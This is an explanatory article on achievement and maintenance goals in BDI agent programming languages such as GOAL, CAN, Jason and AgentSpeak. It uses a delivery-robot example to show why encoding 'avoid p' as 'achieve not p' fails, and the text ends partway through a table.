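# Achievement and maintenance goals in BDI agent programming languages, and how "avoid p" should be written

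## What do achieving and maintaining mean in a BDI agent program?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a way of building software agents, programs that keep acting in a changing environment without a person directing each step. A BDI agent chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The model grew out of two works from 1987, Michael Bratman's philosophical account of practical reasoning and Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which was one of the first implementations. These led to a family of programming languages that includes AgentSpeak, Jason, Jadex, 3APL, 2APL and GOAL. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers have since tried agents, many of them BDI agents, as decision-makers for spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots.

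*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) points out that running an agent on plans alone, with its goals specified only outside the program, is often too rigid, because a plan can fail for reasons nobody foresaw at design time. If the program also represents the goal, the agent can check whether the plan worked and look for another if it didn't.

An achievement goal, such as booking a ticket, is a goal to reach a state in which some condition holds, after which the goal is finished. A maintenance goal, such as keeping a battery charged, is a goal to keep a condition true over a stretch of time. A programmer can write "avoid B" either as an achievement goal, to reach a state outside B, or as a maintenance goal, to stay outside B.

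A small example makes the difference easy to check. A delivery robot starts in cell A and must reach cell D. It should avoid cell B. Write p for "the robot is in B" and ¬p for "the robot is not in B". The map allows these routes:

```
A → B → D          short route
A → C → E → D      detour
A → F → B → D      by way of the dead end F
```

Cell F lies next to A, and its only exit leads into B. A robot that has entered F can only stay there or go through B.

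### The parts of an agent and one turn of its cycle

The **belief base** is the set of statements the agent currently holds true. Believing a statement means only that it is in this set or follows from it. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) stresses that this view of the world may be partial or wrong. According to *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020), many languages store only positive facts and treat a statement as false when they cannot find or derive it. Jason is an exception because it also lets the programmer store explicit negative facts. Under the usual convention, the robot believes ¬p whenever "I am in B" is missing from its belief base. If its position sensor fails and it then rolls into B, it continues to believe ¬p.

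The **goal base** is the set of goals the agent currently has. Not every language has one. In AgentSpeak, as formalised in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011), a program consists of beliefs and plans, and goals appear as events and as steps inside plans.

The **plan library** holds recipes which the programmer has written in advance. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a context (what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable) and a body (the actions and subgoals to carry out). In AgentSpeak's notation the robot might have these two:

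```
+!at(d) : at(a) <- move(b); move(d).
+!at(d) : at(a) <- move(c); move(e); move(d).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of a goal to be at D. The context follows the colon, and the body follows the arrow. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) shortens such a recipe to φ[α]ψ, which means that plan α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ when the agent believes φ. This format has a slot for the condition at the start and one for the result at the end, but none for a condition that should hold while the plan runs.

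**Intentions** are the courses of action the agent has committed to. An interpreter usually stores each one as a stack of partly executed plans. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the interpreter puts the plan for that subgoal on top of the stack.

An interpreter ties the parts together by running the same cycle over and over. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan reduce it to four operations, and the robot's first turn goes like this:

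1. The interpreter collects new events: a sensor reading that puts the robot in A, and a request to be at D.
2. It updates the belief base, which now contains `at(a)`.
3. It looks up plans for the new goal. Both plans have a matching trigger, so both are *relevant*; both contexts hold, so both are *applicable*. It selects one of them, which becomes an intention.
4. It executes one step of that intention, either `move(b)` or `move(c)`.

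Then the next turn begins with fresh sensor readings. In AgentSpeak, the programmer supplies the selection function that makes the choice in step 3. The cycle doesn't check whether either plan body includes a visit to B unless the programmer adds that check, so the robot may well take the short route.

### How to read a transition rule

A prose description leaves some details open, such as exactly when a waiting goal may become active. Language designers settle these details with an operational semantics, a set of rules that define exactly which step an agent program may take next. The framework of van Riemsdijk and colleagues has about a dozen of these transition rules, and one of the shortest is enough to show the format.

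In their framework a goal has four components, g(Run, Idle, state, π). The last one, π, is the goal's current plan, with ε for "no plan". The state is either SUSPENDED (the agent has the goal but is not pursuing it) or ACTIVE. Run and Idle are lists of instructions, each pairing a condition with one of the actions ACTIVATE, SUSPEND and DROP. The instructions in Run apply while the goal has a plan, those in Idle when it has none. (The paper's own letters for the two lists are C and E, which would clash with the robot's cells.) With Bel for the belief base, the rule for activating a goal that has no plan yet is:

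$$\frac{\langle c, \text{ACTIVATE}\rangle \in \text{Idle} \qquad \text{Bel} \models c}{\langle \text{Bel},\ g(\text{Run}, \text{Idle}, \text{SUSPENDED}, \varepsilon)\rangle \rightarrow \langle \text{Bel},\ g(\text{Run}, \text{Idle}, \text{ACTIVE}, \varepsilon)\rangle}$$

The premises are above the line. Below it is a step, with the situation before the step on the left of the arrow and the situation after it on the right. The agent may take the step whenever all the premises hold. The two premises here are that the goal has an instruction to activate on some condition c, and that c follows from the belief base (written ⊨). The step only changes SUSPENDED to ACTIVE. The beliefs stay the same, and there is still no plan, which a different rule supplies.

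The robot's goal to be at D enters the goal base suspended and without a plan. Achievement goals in this framework have the instruction ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩, and "true" follows from any belief base, so the robot can activate the goal at once. Other goal types use the same construct with different conditions in the two lists. All of these conditions are tests on the belief base, not on the world itself.

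### Goals about states and goals about actions

Telling the robot to "be at D" gives it a declarative goal, a goal about which state should hold. Telling it to "drive forward twice" gives it a procedural goal, a goal to carry out actions. Researchers also call these goals-to-be and goals-to-do. If a technician carries the robot to D, that satisfies the declarative goal but not the procedural one.

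Early agent languages mostly used procedural goals. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002) blamed this for the long-standing gap between logics of agency, which reason about desired states, and the languages people programmed in. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002) treated the two as aspects of a single goal, which combines a description of the desired state with a set of plans for reaching it. The split has persisted. De Silva and colleagues class PRS, JACK and Jason as procedural and GOAL and 2APL as declarative, and they distinguish the two kinds of goal by whether a change in the agent's beliefs can end them. An agent drops a declarative goal when it comes to believe that the desired state holds, whereas no change of belief ends a procedural goal.

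van Riemsdijk and colleagues sort the goal types of the agent literature into a small tree. Perform goals, to execute certain actions, sit on the procedural side. The declarative side divides by how many states a goal is about. An achieve goal concerns a single state, the one in which the condition holds. So does a query goal, which is a goal to have some piece of information. A maintain goal concerns many states, since the condition must hold in each of them. Active Components' *Chapter 6. Using Goals*, part of the documentation for the Jadex platform, has everyday cases: a cleaning robot finding out where the nearest waste bin is (query), and a controller keeping a reactor's temperature below a limit (maintain).

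Maintenance goals are easy to miss in real programs because they often go unwritten. Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2020) note in *Agent programming in the cognitive era* that AgentSpeak left them out when it simplified PRS. In such a language, a programmer who wants a charged battery writes a plan triggered by the belief that the battery is low. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) object in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* that the reason for the plan, to keep the charge above some threshold, then exists only in the designer's mind. At run time the agent has an intention with no goal attached to it. The robot could also have a plan, triggered by believing p, that drives it out of B, but its program would not record that it was supposed to stay out.

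### Traces and the operators ◇, □ and U

To compare goals about one state with goals about many, one needs a way of talking about whole runs. A trace is the sequence of states that an agent and its environment pass through. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing traces, and Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, use it to define goals. In their definition a trace M is an infinite sequence of states with numbered positions, and "M, i ⊨ φ" means that φ is true of M as seen from position i. The three operators have these truth conditions:

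- **◇φ**, "at some time from now on, φ". M, i ⊨ ◇φ if and only if there is a position k ≥ i with M, k ⊨ φ.
- **□φ**, "at every time from now on, φ". M, i ⊨ □φ if and only if M, k ⊨ φ for every position k ≥ i.
- **φ U ψ**, "φ until ψ". M, i ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a position k ≥ i with M, k ⊨ ψ, and M, j ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k.

"From now on" includes now, because k may equal i. The formula φ U ψ is false if ψ never holds, even if φ always holds.

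Two of the three operators can be defined from the third. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) takes U as basic and defines ◇φ as "true U φ" and □φ as ¬◇¬φ. Putting ¬p in place of φ in the second definition gives

□¬p = ¬◇p.

So "always not p" means the same as "it is not the case that p ever happens", or ¬◇p. Putting the negation after the diamond gives ◇¬p, which means that p is false at some time.

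With these operators van Riemsdijk and colleagues give each type of goal a formula:

| Goal | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| achieve φ | ◇φ | φ holds at some time |
| maintain φ | □φ | φ holds at every time |
| query φ | ◇(believes φ ∨ believes ¬φ) | the agent at some time has an answer |
| perform a | ◇done(a) | the agent has at some time done a |

The first two rows give the core readings. De Silva and colleagues use terms from program verification, describing achievement as *reachability* (the run gets to a state where φ holds) and maintenance as an *invariant* (φ holds in all states).

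A formula only sorts traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not. It does not make the agent act, so van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferred runs that the agent has also "chosen to put effort into bringing about". For ◇φ, it is fairly clear that this effort means finding a plan, running it, and trying again if it fails. The effort is less clear for □φ, since an agent might act only after φ has failed (a reactive maintenance goal), or might act or hold back because it predicts that φ will fail (a proactive one).

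The φ in these formulas can also be about either the world or the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong about the world. Dennis and colleagues deliberately verify that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, which is weaker than □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. They do so on the grounds that one can examine an agent's choices exhaustively but not the world's response to them. The robot with the dead sensor, sitting in B and believing ¬p, satisfies the weaker property even though it violates □¬bad.

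### The two routes compared

Suppose that the robot stays in D once it has arrived. The short route and the detour then give these traces:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, 5, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | A | B | D | D | D |
| Is p true? | no | **yes** | no | no | no |
| Detour | A | C | E | D | D |
| Is p true? | no | no | no | no | no |

On the detour, p is false at every position, so □¬p is true. On the short route, p is true at position 1, so □¬p is false. ◇¬p is true on both routes because each has at least one position where p is false. Only the detour therefore satisfies the maintenance reading of "avoid B" (□¬p), while both routes satisfy the achievement reading (◇¬p).

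We let the robot stand in D forever only to make the traces infinite. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) presents both the finite and infinite versions of the logic, and in the finite version the positions stop at the end of the trace. If both traces end when the robot arrives in D, the verdicts do not change.

A robot that drives from A into the dead end F and stays there forever satisfies □¬p but never delivers anything. Besides avoiding B, the robot therefore needs the achievement goal ◇d, where d means "the robot is in D". The detour is the only route on the map that satisfies both formulas. A robot in F has not yet violated □¬p, but it can no longer reach D without doing so.

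Position 0 already makes ◇¬p true on every one of these routes, because the robot starts in A and so is not in B.

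## What happens to an achievement goal that already holds?

Suppose the delivery robot is in D, believes that it is there, and receives the goal to be at D. In some languages, the agent cannot have a goal that it believes already holds. In others, the agent adopts the goal but drops it before any plan runs. In the rest, the interpreter looks for a plan and runs it, just as it would if the robot were somewhere else.

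### Languages in which the agent cannot hold the goal

GOAL, the language of de Boer and colleagues, has the test built into its definition of a mental state. A mental state is a belief base Bel together with a goal base, and a formula γ may be in the goal base only if

- Bel ⊭ γ, meaning that γ does not already follow from the agent's beliefs, and
- γ is consistent, so that at least one state could satisfy it.

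A further condition adds consequences. If γ is a goal and implies γ′, then γ′ is a goal as well, provided that it passes the same two tests. From the first test comes the axiom

believes(φ) → ¬goal(φ).

A robot that believes it is in D therefore doesn't have the goal of being in D, whatever its program contains. The action for adding a goal, adopt(φ), is undefined when Bel ⊨ φ. If the scheduler picks that action, the agent skips it, and its beliefs and goals don't change.

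The same constraint applies to goals that the agent achieves later. After each ordinary action, the agent removes every goal ψ that its new belief base Bel′ entails. De Boer and colleagues call this default blind commitment, meaning that the agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved the goal. A programmer can override the default with an explicit drop action.

When a goal already holds in part, two of the printed definitions can conflict. Suppose that the robot is in A with a parcel aboard, and write k for "the parcel is aboard". The robot does not believe d ∧ k, so it can adopt that conjunction as a goal. The adopt action also adds the consequences that the agent does not yet believe, so d becomes a separate goal but k does not. The parcel then falls off, and the robot deletes k from its beliefs. By the condition on consequences, k should now be a goal. But the definition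 of an ordinary action only allows it to remove goals, so k is not added, and an action that the programmer wrote for the goal k would not fire. The damage is limited because d ∧ k is still in the goal base.

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), an influential logic of intention, sets a stricter condition for having a goal than GOAL does. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, describe this logic's "persistent goal" as one that the agent keeps for as long as it believes the goal is unachieved but still possible. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe ¬φ, whereas GOAL requires only that it not believe φ. A robot with no idea where it is could have the goal d in GOAL, but not as a persistent goal. The difference disappears in a language that treats any statement missing from the agent's beliefs as false.

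Winikoff and colleagues describe another such theory, by van Linder and colleagues (1995), in which an agent has lasting preferences and selects its goals from those that are unfulfilled and realisable. A robot in D would still prefer to be in D, but would not have this as a goal.

### Adopt, activate, drop

In the framework of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, the test is one of the instructions attached to the goal. An achievement goal has a success condition s and a failure condition f, the tests that end it as achieved or as no longer achievable. In the notation g(Run, Idle, state, π), it is

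$$A(s,f) \equiv g(\{\langle s \vee f, \text{DROP}\rangle\},\ \{\langle s \vee f, \text{DROP}\rangle, \langle \text{true}, \text{ACTIVATE}\rangle\})$$

The drop instruction is in both lists, so the agent tests s ∨ f whether or not the goal has a plan. With s = d and the robot already in D, the rules allow these steps:

1. **Adopt.** The rule for adoption has no premises. The goal enters the goal base as g(Run, Idle, SUSPENDED, ε).
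2. **Activate.** The instruction ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩ always applies, so the goal becomes g(Run, Idle, ACTIVE, ε).
3. **Drop.** Idle contains ⟨d ∨ f, DROP⟩. Since Bel ⊨ d, also Bel ⊨ d ∨ f, and the agent removes the goal.

Step 2 is necessary because the drop rules apply only to active goals, so the agent has to activate a suspended goal before dropping it.

After step 2 the goal is active and has no plan, which is normally when the agent generates one. The rule for that is:

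$$\frac{\neg\exists \langle c,a\rangle \in \text{Idle}.\ (\text{Bel} \models c) \wedge (a \neq \text{ACTIVATE})}{\langle \text{Bel},\ g(\text{Run},\text{Idle},\text{ACTIVE},\varepsilon)\rangle \rightarrow \langle \text{Bel},\ g(\text{Run},\text{Idle},\text{ACTIVE},mer(g,\text{Bel}))\rangle}$$

Here *mer* (for means-end reasoning) is the function that returns a plan. The premise is that Idle contains no SUSPEND or DROP instruction whose condition currently holds. ⟨d ∨ f, DROP⟩ is such an instruction, so the premise is false and the agent can't generate a plan. The premise has to exempt ACTIVATE, because otherwise ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩ would always block plan generation for every achievement goal. This goal also has no instruction to suspend and no plan to execute or discard, so none of the other rules applies and the agent can only drop it.

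The agent processes one goal per step, so it may work on something else between steps 2 and 3. If that work takes the robot out of D and the robot updates its beliefs, Bel no longer entails d. The premise of the plan rule then becomes true, and the agent pursues the goal as usual. The outcome depends on the belief base at the time of the step, not at the time of the request.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues also define a variant with an empty Run list:

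$$A'(s,f) \equiv g(\{\},\ \{\langle s \vee f, \text{DROP}\rangle, \langle \text{true}, \text{ACTIVATE}\rangle\})$$

For a goal that holds from the start, this changes nothing, because all three steps use only the Idle list. The difference appears once a plan is running. Suppose a robot has the goal to be at C and a plan that drives to C and then on to E. Under A, the robot drops the goal and the rest of the plan when it reaches C. Under A′, it completes the plan, ends at E, where the condition is false, and generates a new plan, even though its trace already satisfies ◇(at C). A′ is therefore stricter than the achievement formula, and it suits a plan that the agent shouldn't leave half finished.

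Even a goal to carry out actions can "already hold" under these rules. The framework defines a perform goal as A′(succeeded(g), false), where succeeded(g) is a belief that the agent adds when it completes a plan for g and deletes when it generates a new one. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that if an agent adopts the same perform goal twice, one completed plan ends both. By the same rules, if a robot has carried out a request to "drive forward twice" and then receives the same request again, it should drop the new goal without driving. The old belief is still in its belief base and prevents it from generating a new plan, which is the step that would delete the belief. Giving each adopted goal its own identifier, as van Riemsdijk and colleagues suggest, avoids this.

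### The Goal construct in CAN

CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), the plan language of Winikoff and colleagues, has a construct Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the set of plans P, failing if f becomes true". While P runs, a rule called *check* replaces it with an exception as soon as s or f follows from the beliefs. This rule takes precedence over all others. For the robot in D, the first step turns P into the exception for d before any part of P has run. The second step turns the whole goal into "true", a completed program, and deletes it from the set of goals.

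Unlike A(s, f), which merges the two conditions into a single test, CAN keeps success and failure apart. This matters when the goal is one line of a longer plan:

```
Goal(d, P, f) ; unload
```

If d already holds, the first line succeeds and the robot unloads. If f holds, the first line fails and so does the sequence.

Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, revised these rules for a successor language, CANPLAN2. One rule initialises a goal only if Bel ⊭ s ∨ f. Another replaces Goal(s, P, f) with the finished program *nil* whenever Bel ⊨ s. An agent counts as having adopted the goal only after the initialisation rule has applied. The robot in D therefore completes the goal without adopting it, which puts CANPLAN2 between GOAL and A(s, f).

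Sardina and Padgham also claim that agents in CAN and its first successor sometimes pursue goals they have already achieved. This is hard to reconcile with the precedence of the *check* rule, at least within a single intention, but it makes more sense for an agent with several intentions. A CAN agent tests a goal only when it takes a step in the intention that contains it, so if a different intention brings s about, the agent keeps the goal for a while. A CANPLAN2 agent instead checks all its active goals at the end of every cycle. Sardina and Padgham prove that if such an agent starts with no active goal whose success or failure condition it believes, then it has none at the end of any later cycle.

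Quick dropping doesn't help much if something keeps recreating the goal. CANPLAN2 lets a programmer write rules that generate goals from beliefs, and this one is for a cleaning robot:

```
RoomDirty ∧ ¬Busy  ⇝  Goal(¬RoomDirty, !clean, HasWork)
```

The agent adds the goal when it believes the left-hand side and does not already have the same goal as a top-level program. The rule does not test the success condition, which is harmless here because the left-hand side includes RoomDirty. If the left-hand side were only ¬Busy, an idle robot in a clean room would repeatedly add the goal and complete it in one step. Winikoff and colleagues have a similar example, in which a cat's plan for becoming hungry adds the belief "hungry" before posting the goal "not hungry". Both goals have a negated success condition, and both programs ensure that this condition is false when the agent adds the goal.

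### Plan patterns in Jason

Hübner and colleagues get a comparable result in Jason without a new goal construct. They rewrite the programmer's plans according to a pattern. Applied to the robot's two plans, their declarative-goal pattern (DG) gives:

```
+!at(d) : at(d) <- true.
+!at(d) : at(a) <- move(b); move(d); ?at(d).
+!at(d) : at(a) <- move(c); move(e); move(d); ?at(d).
+at(d)  : true  <- .dropGoal(at(d), true).
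```

The first plan covers the case where the goal already holds. Its body is "true", so it succeeds without doing anything. The test `?at(d)` at the end of the next two plans makes them fail if the robot has made its moves and still isn't in D. The last plan ends the goal early, as a success, if the robot comes to believe that it is in D while another plan is running. It could not replace the first plan, because it is triggered only when the robot gains the belief `at(d)`, and a robot that has been in D all along already has that belief.

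In the framework of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a premise blocks plan generation for a goal that already holds. In Jason, the protection depends on plan order. If g holds and the context of another plan also holds, both that plan and the empty plan are applicable, and the agent does nothing only if it selects the empty one. Hübner and colleagues assume that the interpreter tries plans in program order. With a different selection function, the agent might run a full plan for a goal it has already reached. The robot avoids this problem under any selection function because it never believes `at(a)` and `at(d)` together.

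Further patterns control how firmly the agent holds on to a goal:

| Pattern | What it adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BDG, backtracking | `-!g : true <- !g.` | after a failed plan, the agent tries the goal again |
| EBDG, exclusive backtracking | a belief marking each plan already tried | the agent tries no plan twice before it reaches g |
| BCG, blind commitment | `+!g : true <- !g.` as the last plan for g | the agent keeps the goal even when no other plan is applicable |
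| SMC, single-minded | `+f : true <- .dropGoal(g, false).` | the agent gives up, as a failure, on coming to believe f |
| RCG, relativised | `-m : true <- .dropGoal(g, true).` | the agent ends the goal, as a success, on losing its motivation m |
| OMC, open-minded | the plans for both f and m | the agent ends the goal in either case |

All of these normally include the empty first plan, so even the most stubbornly committed agent does nothing about a goal that already holds. They have no equivalent for a goal that is already impossible. The SMC plan runs when f is added to the belief base. If f is "battery low" and the battery was low before the request came in, no new event occurs, and the agent starts pursuing the goal. A(s, f) avoids this problem because it tests f in the same way as s.

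Hübner and colleagues also show how a programmer can keep an agent pursuing an achievement goal by making the goal "deliberately unachievable". Their museum robot has the goal `patrol` with `night` as its motivation. Nothing in the program ever adds the belief `patrol`, so the goal never holds, and the robot patrols until it stops believing that it is night.

### Languages in which a plan runs anyway

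AgentSpeak without these patterns has no such protection. It has two kinds of goal, as Vieira and colleagues define it. A test goal `?g` succeeds if g matches one of the agent's beliefs. For an achievement goal `!g`, the interpreter goes straight to the plan library without first comparing g with the belief base. Although `!at(d)` looks like a description of a state, it works as the name of a procedure. Hübner and colleagues consider this useful, since programmers sometimes want a plain procedure, and they give an example of what it can lead to:

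```
+!l(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(X,Y).
```

This plan handles the goal of being at location (X, Y), and its context tests only the battery charge. A charged robot therefore executes `go(X,Y)` even if it is already there.

With the delivery robot's original two plans, the goal `!at(d)` fails if the robot is already in D. Both plans have the context `at(a)`, so neither is applicable, and the lack of an applicable plan is one of the three causes of plan failure that Hübner and colleagues list. If the goal is the first step of a longer plan, such as `!at(d); unload`, the robot never unloads, even though it is in the right place, because that step has failed. If the programmer has written no plan for handling the failure, Jason either posts the goal again or drops the whole intention, depending on a setting. The one-line empty plan in the DG pattern prevents this failure.

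PRS is harder to place because its goals can name a condition. In de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *An Operational Semantics for a Fragment of PRS*, the program !φ is a request to bring about φ, and each plan can state the condition χ that it achieves. Their rule Ev2 handles such a request. With Lib for the plan library and *Acts* for the actions executed so far, it is:

$$\frac{\Delta = \{\psi\theta : G\theta \mid e : \chi;\psi \leftarrow G \in \text{Lib},\ \chi\theta \models \varphi\} \neq \emptyset}{[\text{Bel}, \textit{Acts}, !\varphi] \rightarrow [\text{Bel}, \textit{Acts}, \varphi : (\Delta)]}$$

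In this rule, e is the event that a plan responds to, ψ is the plan's context, G is its body and θ fills in the variables. The premise requires at least one plan in the library to have a result that implies φ, but it does not refer to the belief base. The next rule, Sel, picks a plan from Δ whose context follows from the beliefs, so it tests ψ but not φ. When the plan body finishes, another rule discards the remaining alternatives, also without testing φ.

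So Ev2 does lack the test, and no neighbouring rule supplies it. Under the published rules, a PRS agent that already believes φ still runs an applicable plan for φ. The semantics does test φ first in one case, a construct for preserving a condition during a task, which posts !φ only when φ no longer follows from the beliefs. A programmer can also put the test in the plan body, with one branch for φ and another for ¬φ. The rules cover only a fragment of OpenPRS, an implementation of PRS, so they don't establish whether OpenPRS itself tests φ before looking for a plan.

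The constructs also differ in what happens when the condition comes true halfway through a plan:

| Construct | Agent believes s when the goal arrives | Agent comes to believe s while a plan runs |
|---|---|---|
| GOAL | cannot adopt the goal | removes the goal after the current action |
| A(s, f) | adopts, activates, drops | drops the goal and the rest of the plan |
| A′(s, f) | adopts, activates, drops | finishes the plan, then tests s |
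| Goal(s, P, f) in CAN | succeeds without running P | stops P and succeeds |
| DG pattern in Jason | runs the empty first plan | ends the plan as a success |
| `!g` in plain AgentSpeak | runs an applicable plan, or fails if there is none | finishes the plan |
| !φ in the PRS semantics | runs an applicable plan, or fails if there is none | finishes the plan |

### Why dropping is sensible for an ordinary achievement goal

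Winikoff and colleagues derived CAN's rules from a list of properties that a rational agent's goals should have. Two of them, that goals be consistent with each other and known to the agent, don't matter here. The other three do:

- **Persistent.** The agent deletes a goal only when the goal succeeds or when there is some other good reason.
- **Unachieved.** The agent drops a goal to achieve s when s is true, even in the middle of a plan.
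- **Possible.** The agent drops the goal, as a failure, when f is true.

They turn the three into one requirement on the sequence of states S₀, S₁, S₂, … that results from pursuing Goal(s, P, f). The sequence must end at the first state that satisfies s ∨ f, or be infinite if no state does. If the goal already holds, that first state is S₀, so the sequence contains only S₀. The goal succeeds and the agent does nothing.

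In their example, a hungry cat is on its way to food on a table when it finds food on a shelf. It should eat there and forget the table. If someone has moved the food from the table, however, the cat should not give up its goal just because it has reached the table. In both cases, the goal is achieved only when the cat has reached food, however much of the plan it has carried out. By the same reasoning, a cat that is sitting next to food before it has made any plan has already achieved its goal.

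The formula ◇s supports the same conclusion. If a goal is a set of preferred runs and s is true now, then every possible continuation satisfies ◇s. The goal now gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another, and driving the robot around to reach D would use battery charge without making the goal any more achieved.

The procedural languages can have an advantage when an agent's beliefs are wrong, because every test in the table is a test of belief. If the robot wrongly believes that it is in D, a GOAL agent rejects the goal and a CAN agent treats it as achieved, while a plain AgentSpeak agent with a suitable plan might drive to D and correct the mistake. This advantage disappears if the plan's context relies on the same false belief, and the example is a stronger argument for better sensing or an explicit check than for running every plan regardless.

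Dropping is also final, so after A(s, f) has gone through its three steps, no goal remains in the goal base to make the agent react if someone pushes the robot out of D a minute later. That is usually fine for a delivery, because the robot only had to get there once, but "avoid B" written as a goal to achieve ¬p requires p to stay false even after the goal is dropped.

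## What goes wrong when "avoid p" is written as "achieve not p"?

System designers often think in terms of goals like "prevent P from becoming true", as Hübner and colleagues point out. In a language with achievement goals only, the obvious way to tell the delivery robot to avoid B is to give it the goal of achieving ¬p, where p is "the robot is in B". Suppose, then, that the robot has two goals:

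- *deliver* = A(d, false), to be in D
- *avoid* = A(¬p, false), to be outside B

The robot never gives up either goal as impossible, because the failure condition "false" never follows from consistent beliefs. The rules for A(s, f) allow it to drop *avoid* once that goal is active and the robot's beliefs entail ¬p.

The paper by van Riemsdijk and colleagues has no avoidance example, so we applied its rules ourselves to produce the runs below. Each row gives the beliefs and the goal base before a step, then the step. We also assume the robot knows that it can be in only one cell at a time, much as the shopping agent of de Boer and colleagues knows that it cannot be on two web pages at once, so ¬p follows from `at(a)`.

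### Three starting points

**The robot starts in A.**

| Step | Beliefs | Goal base | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(a) | *avoid* suspended, *deliver* suspended | activate *avoid* |
| 2 | at(a) | *avoid* active, *deliver* suspended | drop *avoid*, since ¬p holds |
| 3 | at(a) | *deliver* suspended | activate *deliver* |
| 4 | at(a) | *deliver* active | generate the plan `move(b); move(d)` |
| 5 | at(a) | *deliver* active, with plan | `move(b)` |
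| 6 | **at(b)** | *deliver* active, with plan | `move(d)` |
| 7 | at(d) | *deliver* active | drop *deliver*, since d holds |

By the time the robot chooses a route, its goal base contains nothing about B, so it could have picked the detour in step 4 only by luck.

Changing the order of steps doesn't help. If the robot works on *deliver* first and leaves *avoid* suspended, it can reach B before it activates *avoid*. At that point ¬p no longer holds, so the robot makes a plan to leave, but it has already been in B.

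Even if *avoid* were still in the goal base at step 4, it would not give the planner a reason to choose the detour. The framework assumes that plan generation produces plans that don't interfere with the agent's existing goals or their plans. *Avoid* has no plan to interfere with, because the agent cannot generate one while ¬p holds. The short route also ends outside B, so it doesn't conflict with a goal to reach some state outside B. A planner that rejected the short route would be treating *avoid* as something other than an achievement goal.

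**The robot starts in B.** For this run, we add one move to the map, which lets the robot reverse from B into A.

| Step | Beliefs | Goal base | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **at(b)** | *avoid* suspended, *deliver* suspended | activate *avoid* |
| 2 | **at(b)** | *avoid* active, *deliver* suspended | generate the plan `move(a)` |
| 3 | **at(b)** | *avoid* active, with plan; *deliver* suspended | `move(a)` |
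| 4 | at(a) | *avoid* active, *deliver* suspended | drop *avoid*, since ¬p holds |
| 5 | at(a) | *deliver* suspended | activate *deliver* |
| 6 | at(a) | *deliver* active | generate the plan `move(b); move(d)` |
| 7 | at(a) | *deliver* active, with plan | `move(b)` |
| 8 | **at(b)** | *deliver* active, with plan | `move(d)` |
| 9 | at(d) | *deliver* active | drop *deliver*, since d holds |

Here *avoid* helps by getting the robot out of B, but the robot then drives straight back in. If it had left B towards D instead, a single move would have satisfied both goals, but the robot would have had no avoidance goal on its next delivery from A.

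**The robot has no belief about B.** Its position sensor has never worked, so its belief base contains no location. The outcome depends on how the language defines ¬p. Under the usual closed-world reading, ¬p holds whenever the agent cannot derive p. Under the explicit reading, ¬p holds only if the agent has grounds for believing p is false. We give the robot an extra action, `look`, which reads a marker on the floor.

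| Reading | Step | Beliefs | Goal base | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | 1 | no location | *avoid* suspended, *deliver* suspended | activate *avoid* |
| closed-world | 2 | no location | *avoid* active, *deliver* suspended | drop *avoid*, since `at(b)` is missing |
| explicit | 2 | no location | *avoid* active, *deliver* suspended | generate the plan `look` |
| explicit | 3 | no location | *avoid* active, with plan; *deliver* suspended | `look`, which finds the marker of A |
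| explicit | 4 | at(a) | *avoid* active, *deliver* suspended | drop *avoid*, since ¬p holds |

On the closed-world reading, the robot drops the goal even if it is standing in B. It may then stay there, because both of its delivery plans require the belief `at(a)`. On the explicit reading, it at least tries to find out where it is. If the marker is B's, it leaves as in the second run. But on either reading it drops *avoid* once it believes it is outside B, and it can then take the short route from A.

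### One state or every state

All these runs go wrong for the same reason. The goal's formula is ◇¬p, so one state outside B is enough to make it true, and no later state can make it false.

By contrast, a single visit to B makes □¬p, the formula for staying out of B, permanently false, but no finite time outside B makes it true, because the robot could still enter B on its next move. An agent can therefore finish achieving ¬p, but it cannot finish avoiding p unless the avoidance has an end point. A(s, f) needs a success condition that the agent can test against its current beliefs, and open-ended avoidance has none.

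In the version of GOAL defined by de Boer and colleagues, an agent that has the goal p may also adopt the goal ¬p, provided that it does not already believe ¬p. Each goal has to be consistent, but the goal base does not. This makes sense for achievement goals, because the agent can achieve them one after the other. The robot can therefore have the goals "be in B" and "be outside B" at the same time, and achieve both by driving into B and out again. But an instruction to avoid B should conflict with an instruction to go there.

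Moving p to the failure condition doesn't solve the problem, because a failure condition only determines when the agent drops the goal and doesn't stop the agent from making p true. With the goal A(d, p), the robot may still plan the short route. It moves into B, comes to believe p, and drops the delivery goal as failed, along with the rest of the plan. It is then in B with no goal that would make it leave, which is worse than the first run.

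### Adding "not p" to the delivery goal

Another idea is to combine the two goals into one, "be in D and not in B", or A(d ∧ ¬p, false). The robot cannot drop this goal in A, because d is false there. But look at the short route:

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
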